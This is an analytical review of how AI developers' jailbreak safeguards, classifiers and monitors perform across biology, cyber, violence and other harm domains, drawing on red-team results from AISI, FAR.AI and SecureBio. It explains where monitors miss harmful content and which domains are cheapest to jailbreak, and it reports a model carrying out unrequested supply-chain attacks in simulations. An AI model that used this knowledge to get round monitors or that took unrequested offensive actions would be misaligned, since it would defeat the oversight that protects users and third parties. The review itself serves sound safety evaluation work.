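The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

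A jailbreak's level comes from adding its scores on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth* is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

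A jailbreak with zero capability gain scores CJS-0, however broad it is. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, that finding would probably score CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

A technique scores zero for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability, and higher if it works on many targets or kinds of attack. This is partly because a broad technique, like a universal jailbreak in biology, is more likely to help with every step of a long operation.

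However, this scale measures breadth only within cybersecurity. A technique that unlocked several hacking tasks would get the same breadth score as one that unlocked those tasks plus help with nerve agents and investment fraud. That is reasonable for a cyber scale, but even a full record of CJS scores would not measure general robustness.

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a *critical* jailbreak of Fable 5.1, the next version. It describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal and easy to find and use. A universal jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability on the scale, so it might not count as critical.

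### The biology rewrite of 7 August

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a much narrower classifier that had reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

The engineers did this mainly by rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help health professionals with more of their clinical work.

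Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, which by then went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Legitimate projects can require dangerous work. Developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

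Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers miss. It said only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This is a serious omission, because a classifier can reduce fallbacks in two ways. It can get better at distinguishing a vaccine question from a weapons question, which helps users without necessarily reducing safety. It can also block less readily, which shrinks the safety margin and lets through harmful requests that are less well disguised. Anthropic's illustration shows the blocking boundary moving towards dual-use content, and the company also says the classifier became more discerning. Without the classifier's recall before and after the change, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the 85% reduction came from each.

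### Access for vetted users

Anthropic offers trusted access to researchers whom the rewrite left out. It announced its plans for biologists in June and later opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers life science professionals Mythos and other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

Anthropic handles access for cybersecurity work separately. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, while the Cyber Verification Program gave other security professionals access to Opus models for work that Fable 5 blocks. In September Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 to that programme. It also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, which scans business customers' code and suggests repairs for a person to review. These customers get some of the model's defensive ability without direct access to the model.

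### Fable 5.1 and the change in cyber scope

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that summer, it gave the model Fable 5's safeguards, except that it allowed every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It continued to block the same search in compiled binaries, the files that companies distribute, because attackers more often have only those.

Fable 5.1 adopted this rule on 1 September. For source code, it seems to replace the comparison with other models with a check of what the user is examining. That is easier for a classifier to judge and doesn't change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

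Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports, however, that the company widened the cyber safety margin while it worked on the classifiers, because the new model was better at hacking than its predecessor. Anthropic still expected far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5. The biology safeguards stayed the same.

Unlike the August biology announcement, the card includes a test of cyber recall. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling on this test, which contains examples from the prohibited and high-risk tiers. This is useful evidence that they recognize what their rules cover, but the test doesn't measure recall on wallet theft or scams without malware, since neither is in those tiers.

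Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1's underlying model on other harms, without its production classifiers. Across the 16 policy areas, and without the instructions from Anthropic's apps, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5, mostly because of answers about illegal drugs and, to a lesser extent, disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of those it marked as harmful discouraged drug use. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai, the rate of harmless responses rose to 99.53%. There is no evidence that work on the cyber classifiers caused the decline, but refusals weakened in areas such as drugs while the dedicated protections for hacking stayed strong.

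The same card includes one sign that safeguards can protect outside their intended domain. Anthropic tested whether the model would help build systems for producing or distributing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A few answers gave some technical help, and adding production safeguards such as the cyber classifiers made these less frequent. Anthropic gives no figures and does not separate the cyber classifiers' effect from that of other safeguards. A plausible explanation is that these requests involved writing software and so resembled cyber misuse closely enough to trigger a classifier. If so, the cyber classifiers would not help against requests that involved the same kind of abuse but no programming.

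## OpenAI's shared monitor for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI built a monitoring system to stop biological misuse of its models and later extended it to cybersecurity. The two domains share little subject matter, so the extension gives some idea of how much of a safeguard a developer can reuse in a new domain.

The system dates from 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and then GPT-5. OpenAI treated both as High capability in biology and chemistry, a level that triggers extra safeguards under its policy on severe risks. It did so as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch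 since. By July, when GPT-5.6 came out, one monitor design covered both domains.

### Two tiers and a ceiling

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with two tiers. In the first, a fast classifier checks whether a message relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. If it does, the message goes to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner assigns the content to a category in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. A question about how vaccines work should therefore reach the reasoner, because it is about biology, but not be blocked.

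Anthropic also uses two-stage classifiers, but both of their stages estimate harm, whereas OpenAI's first tier identifies only the topic. OpenAI's design should therefore be fairly easy to extend, because engineers can add a classifier and a part of the taxonomy for the new topic and keep the rest. The reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that can apply any written policy, so it might be able to assess other kinds of harm if the first tier passed them on.

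The first tier also limits what the whole system can catch. If r₁ is the share of harmful content that the first tier passes on, and r₂ is the share of that content that the reasoner blocks, total recall is

R = r₁ × r₂,

which can never be greater than r₁.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 exchanges contain dangerous biology. The first tier classifies 960 of them as biology, and the reasoner blocks 95% of those, or 912, so total recall is 91.2%. A perfect reasoner would raise it to 96%, and only a better first tier could raise it further.

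Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with romance scams. The first tier correctly finds that none of these requests is about biology or cybersecurity, so the reasoner examines none of them. The monitor's recall for romance scams is therefore zero, however good the reasoner is.

OpenAI added activation classifiers, which resemble Anthropic's probes, for Sol and Terra, the two larger of the three GPT-5.6 models. If a classifier indicates that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in the first tier, alongside an updated version of the older topic classifiers. A flag from any one of them sends the message to the reasoner, so the addition can raise r₁ but not lower it. OpenAI trains the activation classifiers separately for each model and aims them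 at sensitive domains, but it reports no test of whether they flag other harms.

### What the GPT-5.6 figures measure

To test the monitor, OpenAI collected difficult examples from real traffic, its own misuse investigations and synthetic conversations, and had specialists check them. The monitor's recall was much higher in biology than in cybersecurity.

| Part of the exchange examined | Biology | Cybersecurity |
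|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

These figures cover both tiers together and exclude the model's own refusals. They also don't include a false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many innocent users the monitor blocked.

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the natural reading is that the monitor flagged the prompt, the answer or both. If so, checking the prompt recovered about half of the biology cases that the answer check missed. In cybersecurity the answer check missed 20.2% of cases and the prompt check recovered only 0.8 percentage points. If the two checks had missed cases independently, overall cyber recall would have been

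1 − (0.251 × 0.202) = 94.9%.

The actual figure of 80.6% suggests that some cyber conversations get past both checks for the same reason. The first tier may misclassify them as ordinary programming and never pass them on.

The monitor did well on unfamiliar biology. OpenAI wrote six new tasks based on scenarios in which an expert develops a novel threat, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used to attempt them. OpenAI calls this an early result, but it is decent evidence of generalization within a domain because the safeguards had focused on known threats.

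The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to fix. Its testers could see the reasoner's chain of thought, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels in real time. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected that further testing would find similar ones.

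An ordinary attacker would not have that access and would probably need longer. But the results make OpenAI's own automated tests look less reassuring. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks. The best one let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added further protections. That last result covers one attack, and AISI's testers kept finding others.

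Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, with similar access and separate success criteria for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. OpenAI reports no biology result from AISI for this model, so AISI's jailbreaks don't show that the cyber safeguards were weaker than the biology ones.

The biology safeguards also had a disappointing result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, first tested GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities with OpenAI's system-level biology filters disabled. After the model's limited release in June, SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the harmless ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.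 The best models on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

The monitoring system's 94.8% recall and the 66% refusal rate on SecureBio's high-risk prompts may differ because the two organisations used different criteria. OpenAI measured recall against examples that it considered high-risk, while SecureBio decided for itself what a model should refuse. A monitor that followed OpenAI's taxonomy perfectly could still fail SecureBio's test if the taxonomy allowed some of SecureBio's prompts. SecureBio's summary also doesn't list which safeguard layers were active. If the monitor was off, the 66% would reflect refusal training alone. An answer that isn't a refusal may still contain little of use to an attacker, since SecureBio noted that such answers vary a lot in risk.

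The main results for GPT-5.6 Sol cover different combinations of layers:

| Result | Tester | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Both tiers of the monitor |
| Safe answers to 94.3% of severe biology prompts | OpenAI | Model alone |
| Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | AISI | Model and real-time safeguards |
| Refusal of 66% of high-risk biology prompts | SecureBio | Biology safeguards, with no list of active layers |

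### Explaining the gap between the domains

The cyber monitor may have had lower recall partly because it was newer. By July 2026, OpenAI had monitored biology for about a year but had treated models as High capability in cybersecurity for only about five months. If the monitor's newness were the main reason, cyber recall should rise quickly from one release to the next. OpenAI says only that the reasoner performed about as well for GPT-5.6 as for GPT-5.5, without separating the two domains. That gives no sign of rapid improvement, although changes to the first tier could have raised overall recall.

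Legitimate use is also a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where OpenAI wants people to be able to debug code, learn about security and look for vulnerabilities in their own software. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that they would also interfere with harmless work, and it let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The company had accepted more false positives than before, but its monitor still missed about a fifth of the harmful test cases.

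OpenAI's trusted access programmes give a sense of how much legitimate work its restrictions affect. Trusted Access for Cyber is open to security professionals who verify their identity and to organisations that apply for their teams. Trusted Access for Biology Research admits vetted life science organisations. The programmes loosen particular dual-use restrictions, such as the one on troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses, but neither removes the monitor or allows the most dangerous kinds of help.

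OpenAI designed a set of tasks to represent useful defensive work. They involved writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders do to find out whether a flaw is serious. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of the tasks with the standard safeguards and 90% with the looser safeguards of Daybreak Blue, a tier of the cyber programme. The later model GPT-6 Astra went from 2.4% to 92%. The standard safeguards therefore block nearly all of this work for ordinary users. The exception under Daybreak Blue seems to be fairly narrow, since even with it Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

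Long tasks might also explain some of the gap. A serious cyberattack can take a model dozens or hundreds of steps, many of which look innocent on their own. OpenAI's later threat model for Astra includes users who split an attack across sessions, accounts and products. A monitor that sees only some of the steps could easily miss the attack. OpenAI has since given its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users.

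A longer attack can also help the defender. If the monitor caught 80.6% of harmful steps and its mistakes were independent, an attacker would get through ten harmful steps undetected with probability 0.194¹⁰, which is less than one in ten million. OpenAI, like Anthropic, therefore worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task. But the monitor's mistakes are not independent when the jailbreak is universal, because one that works on the first step will probably work on many of the others. AISI's results therefore matter more than one would expect from the recall figure.

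Finally, the gap may come partly from the tests. OpenAI used different examples for the two domains and gives no sign that it matched them for difficulty. In tests of the model's own refusals, without the monitor, the model did better in cybersecurity than in biology, the reverse of the monitor results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 98.1% of cyber prompts drawn from real traffic and 94.3% of severe biology prompts. In a later set of jailbreak tests, it refused 59.0% of the cyber attacks and only 10.3% of the severe biology ones. These tests aren't matched either, so they don't show that refusal training works better in cybersecurity, but they do count against the claim that OpenAI's biology protection is simply stronger than its cyber protection.

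My own reading would be too strong if it picked one winner among these explanations.

The overlap between missed prompts and missed answers is evidence against purely random errors. It fits better with the monitor mistaking whole types of cyber work for ordinary programming, or with the taxonomy treating them as acceptable.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model's own refusals

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked mainly on the system around the model. It kept the two-tier monitor and the activation classifiers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but put more effort into the model itself. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

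OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran these tests without the monitor or other production safeguards, so the improvement comes from the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to be stricter with accounts the company considers high-risk, refusing most dual-use cyber work for them.

The size of the improvement partly reflects how OpenAI made the test. It had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models scored badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that changed their approach over several turns. These differed considerably from the attackers used in training, so the result is good evidence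 that the training generalizes to new attacks.

Results from tests of the complete safeguards also mostly improved. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met their criteria for both getting past OpenAI's policies and keeping the model capable. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and it added protections against them. In biology, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the BioTIER requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

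The model's abilities also grew. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI describes testing Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both models solved it. The test measured what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, not how hard that would be.

### Harms without a dedicated monitor

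OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra also covered violence, which the two-tier monitor does not. OpenAI gives these refusal rates for the models alone:

| Jailbreak test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

Astra resisted attacks involving violence about as well as attacks involving biology, and better than those involving cybersecurity, the domain that had worried OpenAI most. So p, as defined earlier, fell sharply for violence even though that domain had no dedicated monitor.

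The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 is a useful comparison because OpenAI was improving the monitor more than the model. On the same tests, refusals of moderate violence stayed at about 22%, while refusals of severe violence rose from 38% to 48%. On difficult prompts from real traffic, the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 93.4% for violent crime and stayed at 98.7% for non-violent crime. OpenAI ran these tests without the monitor, so improving it was unlikely to change the scores. The comparison is still consistent with the idea that work on the model affects more kinds of harm than work on a topic-based monitor.

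Performance on the violent crime prompts may have weakened over a longer period. GPT-5.4 responded safely to 97.1% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol to 93.4%, so the share of unsafe responses more than doubled while OpenAI was strengthening its cyber safeguards. However, OpenAI judged the scores similar and published no margins of error. The older GPT-5.1 scored 95.5%, so the decline may be little more than ordinary variation between models.

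Whether Astra's improvement on violence counts as generalization depends on its training data. If OpenAI's robustness training covered only biology and cybersecurity, the resistance carried over to an unrelated domain. If the training also included violent requests, the result shows only that the same method works in several domains when a developer applies it to each. OpenAI describes robustness training for biology and cybersecurity but does not say whether it also covered violence. The held-out attacker tests resistance to new attack methods but does not test whether that resistance extends to new kinds of harm.

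There is less evidence about fraud. OpenAI says that in tasks where the model can take actions, Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to help commit fraud or plan a violent attack. These tests use difficult examples based on real traffic, and the jailbreak tests have no fraud category. Astra may therefore be better at recognizing ordinary requests for help with a scam without being any better at resisting fraudsters who disguise their requests.

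Even a very robust model lets more attacks succeed in domains that have no monitor. Combining Astra's refusal rates with GPT-5.6's monitor recall gives a rough illustration, assuming that the model and the monitor fail independently. OpenAI trains them separately to make their failures less alike, though a good jailbreak could still defeat both. For severe biology, 1.8% of attacks get past the model and the monitor misses 5.2% of those, so about 0.09% succeed. For severe violence, which has no monitor, 1.7% succeed, about 18 times as many. But in cybersecurity, 8.5% get past the model and the monitor misses 19.4% of those, so 1.6% succeed, almost the same as for violence. The test sets are too different for these numbers to be real success rates, but they do show that a domain with its own monitor can be no better protected than one without.

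OpenAI has system-level protection for some other harms. One safeguard combines warning signs across conversations to help the model recognize risks of violence and self-harm. With Astra, OpenAI also introduced a monitor that is not tied to any topic. It reads the model's chain of thought and actions whenever the model uses tools, with a few exceptions, and can stop the task. The monitor checks for AI agents going beyond what their users wanted, such as by transferring private data without permission.

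Some evidence supports having such a monitor. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated cyber tests with its cyber classifiers turned off, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own earlier tests, by contrast, Astra never tried to attack decoy systems that GPT-5.6 Sol often targeted. Better refusal of harmful requests evidently doesn't guarantee better behaviour on legitimate ones. The new monitor has the opposite limitation, since an agent that sends scam messages exactly as a fraudster instructed is doing only what its user wanted.

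## The same models attacked in several harm domains

OpenAI tested biology, cybersecurity and violence with different sets of prompts, so a gap between two of its scores may come from the prompts rather than the safeguards. Outside testers have made cleaner comparisons by attacking one model in several domains with the same people or the same tools. The UK AI Security Institute did this in 2025, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems by attacking them, did it on a larger scale in July 2026. Wherever they found a gap between biology and other harms, biology was better protected.

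### Five hours against ten minutes

The UK AI Security Institute measures a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it extracts prohibited information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would supply it. By late 2025 the institute had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested, so its comparisons show only how long each safeguard delays an expert.

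In one comparison, the experts attacked the same unnamed model for biological misuse and for other kinds of harm. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave the times for this and two other comparisons in a talk called *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

| What differed | Longer time | Shorter time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm domain, same model | 5 hours (biology) | 10 minutes (other harms) | 30 |
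| Release date, six months apart | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes | About 40 |
| Developer, latest models | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 |

The choice of domain therefore mattered nearly as much as the difference between two models released six months apart, and more than the choice of developer.

Davies attributes the domain gap to developers' investment in a narrow set of misuse requests. The institute gives two more specific reasons: some monitors act on only one category, and categories with few benign uses are easier to defend. If missing monitors cause the gap, developers can close it by building more of them, but if legitimate use causes it, some of the gap should remain because the new monitors will have to let more through. OpenAI's cyber monitor had lower recall than its biology monitor, which fits the second explanation, but the cyber monitor was also newer, which could account for the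 difference.

The institute also found that some malicious requests within protected categories got a direct answer without a jailbreak. A five-hour average for biology could therefore hide individual questions that take no effort to get answered.

Neither Davies nor the institute says which "other" harms the ten-minute attacks involved. If they included chemical weapons, protection didn't extend to a domain close to biology. A failure to cover mostly unrelated harms, such as fraud or harassment, would be less surprising. The comparison is good evidence of a large gap in protection, but it doesn't show much about how far from biology the gap begins.

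### Capability and robustness

The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition that covered many kinds of harm. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies says that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to recognize malicious requests in any domain, which would have made them robust without separate work on safeguards.

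More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better. GPQA is also a crude measure of capability, and Davies called it flawed. But the weak correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone protects a model. The institute concluded that safeguards are strong mostly where developers have worked on them. It also pointed out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor is too weak to interpret everything the model can.

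This correlation doesn't rule out that training can produce general robustness. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on violence, for example, came partly from new training methods, though its greater ability may also have contributed. The correlation is only evidence against expecting robustness to improve without deliberate work.

### How rough a measure time is

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that it depends on what the testers already know. The biology attack that took ten minutes used a publicly known weakness, while the one that took over seven hours required the experts to develop something new. Having developed it, they might need only ten minutes to attack the next model with the same weakness.

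Luck matters too. Suppose that finding a jailbreak is pure chance, with the same probability of success in every minute, and that two domains are equally hard. The probability that one search takes at least k times as long as the other is then

2 ÷ (1 + k),

which is about 6% for k = 30. If the five hours and the ten minutes each came from a single search, chance alone would be an unlikely but possible explanation. The institute's broader experience makes it much less likely, since it reports that jailbreaks outside biology are often much easier to find.

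The institute has warned against overinterpreting its times. It had little time to test Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026 and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. SC Media quotes it as saying that the effort involved was "not a measure of the relative robustness" of those safeguards.

UK AISI's 2026 results don't update the comparison between domains. They cover biology for Anthropic's classifiers in February and cybersecurity for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer, but the institute published no times for both domains on the same model. It had said it would aim to publish regular editions of its trends report, but its blog listed no second edition up to late October. The blog did list a framework from early 2026 for measuring how much models can help with fraud and cybercrime, but not how hard it is to get past their safeguards.

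### FAR.AI's test of five domains

FAR.AI measured robustness by the number of jailbreaks found and the dollars spent. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They wrote 72 harmful requests for each domain. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and the other half made a harmful purpose obvious.

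The team collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. None of the attacks adapted to the target model, which made the test easy to repeat but left out the methods that work best against strong safeguards.

The researchers tested each attack on eight requests in a domain, then on 24, then on all 72. An attack advanced to the next stage only if it succeeded on at least half of the requests. They called an attack universal in a domain if it worked on at least 54 of that domain's 72 requests (75%).

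None of the attacks was universal in any domain against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Against Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's were universal in at least one domain. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, the counts were 63 (about 6% of the random attacks) and 385 (more than three quarters of the expert's).

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for the other two models. These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

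The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound. If 0.3% of the random attacks had been capable of working, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The true share is therefore probably below 0.3%, and the researchers worked out what it would cost to find something that rare. The bound applies only to attackers who search in the same way. The UK institute's testers, who did find universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, had much more access and could adapt their attacks. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models take a determined expert weeks to break, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

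### Biology as the exception

Gemini and Grok are more informative about gaps between domains, because their safeguards failed in some domains and held in another. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply before confirming them:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack.

The table sets these costs beside the share of undisguised technical requests that each company's system blocked before the model answered.

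| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Over $14,200 | 80.6% | Over $14,200 | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| Chemical | $102 | 38.9% | $307 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 2.8% | $393 | 0% | 19.9% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 5.6% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 80.6% |

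No one, not even the expert, found a universal biology jailbreak for Gemini or Grok 4.5. Some of the expert's attacks worked reliably in as many as four other domains and failed only in biology. Because the model and the attack stayed the same and only the subject changed, this is the clearest published evidence of protection that doesn't generalize. The protection didn't extend even to chemistry, the domain that has the most in common with biology.

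Judging from the blocking figures, this is probably because both companies had a filter that stopped most biology requests before they reached the model, and little or no such filtering for explosives or cyber. A filter isn't enough on its own, though. Grok's filter blocked 38.9% of plain chemistry requests, but a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 75%, so the successful attacks almost certainly got through some requests that the filter would have blocked in plain form.

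The other four domains are close enough in cost that their order may mean little. In the table, Grok was cheapest to jailbreak in chemistry and, of these four domains, most expensive in cyber. But the launch post lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. This lower figure seems to come from a simpler calculation that divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found.

Some of the biology gap could also come from the grading. The researchers used an automated grader to identify successful answers and checked it against human judgements of 600 answers. It rarely counted a failure as a success, but it missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyber. If those rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48 successes on average and usually fall short of the required 54. The same jailbreak in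 cyber would be credited with about 64 and easily pass.

That calculation probably overstates the problem, since ten attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 passed in biology. The biology miss rate is also based on only 60 answers. Still, people confirmed that those 60 were successful biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a count of zero universal jailbreaks doesn't mean that biology attacks always fail.

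Gleave attributes the gap partly to history. Developers began with biology, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and a safeguard takes about a year to get ready for use. He also thinks the line between safe and dangerous is clearer in biology. In chemistry, international conventions publish the names of the weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. A treaty's list may therefore help developers start writing a chemical classifier's rules, but the overlap with industry may make those rules hard to complete.

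He sees less room for a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, because malicious code can look like ordinary system software and coding tools bring in much of developers' revenue. But GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most plain cyber requests and yielded no universal jailbreak in any domain, so protection is possible despite commercial pressure. The Cognitive Revolution takes the biology results as a sign that Google and SpaceXAI know how to harden a model but hadn't done so in other domains. That seems right for explosives and nuclear weapons, where few legitimate users would notice a stricter filter, but less certain for cyber.

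### Signs of broader protection

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that safeguards can work even where a developer hasn't built a dedicated block. Its system stopped few plain requests about chemistry or explosives before the model answered, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in either domain. The model's own refusals or a check during the answer must have stopped them, but FAR.AI tested the complete service from outside and couldn't separate the two.

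If the model itself stopped the attacks, its refusal training gave fairly broad protection against common attacks, but that protection was probably shallow. Most of OpenAI's severe biology jailbreaks worked on Sol without its production safeguards, and in another test OpenAI found that the model alone resisted attacks about as well as GPT-5.5. A model can resist a broad range of public techniques and still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

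Fable 5 offers less evidence either way. Its system blocked every plain request in all five domains, so FAR.AI had no domain with weaker protection to compare. Anthropic also narrowed the biology classifier in August, so the July test result may not apply to the later version.

Refusals were uneven even without a jailbreak. When the researchers repeated each technical request ten times, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 7 of the 36 on radiological and nuclear weapons, 4 on explosives, 3 on cyber and 1 on biology. It had classified nearly all of the technical requests as harmful when asked to rate them, so the main problem wasn't failing to recognize the danger. The harmful answers fit the UK institute's finding that some malicious requests succeed without an attack.

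None of the four main models complied with an undisguised request that made its harmful purpose obvious. But once the models were under attack, attackers found it barely harder to get answers to these requests than to the technical ones. Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers see little point in hardening models against stated intent when an attacker can rephrase. These results suggest that recognizing harmful intent, which could help in any domain, protects against careless users much better than against jailbreaks.

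### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

Comparing Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 comes closest to testing a model before and after its developer strengthens safeguards in one domain. The expert found 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the expert found a similar or larger number for Grok 4.5. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

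The chance p that an attempt at misuse succeeds seems to have fallen for biology and to have stayed about the same or risen in the other domains. This is evidence against generalization, because whatever SpaceXAI changed to prevent biological misuse had no visible benefit elsewhere, even for chemical weapons.

The counts are much weaker evidence that protecting biology harmed the other domains. Grok 4.5 is a new model, and SpaceXAI may have changed its training data, abilities and refusals all at once. If the new model follows complicated instructions more readily, it might also be easier to jailbreak wherever no filter intervenes. Engineers might have neglected the other domains while working on biology, but two unrelated changes in the same release would produce the same counts. Separating these explanations would require testing Grok 4.5 with the biology safeguard on and off, which FAR.AI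 could not do through the public interface.

The fall from 10 universal jailbreaks to 0 may also overstate the improvement in biology safeguards. A jailbreak counts as universal only if it works on at least 54 of 72 requests, so a modest improvement could disqualify several attacks that were near the threshold. The ten came from a pool of attacks that shared many techniques, so one fix might have stopped them all.

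The test conditions differed slightly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 about two weeks earlier and with a lower limit on answer length, but that limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers, too few to explain much.

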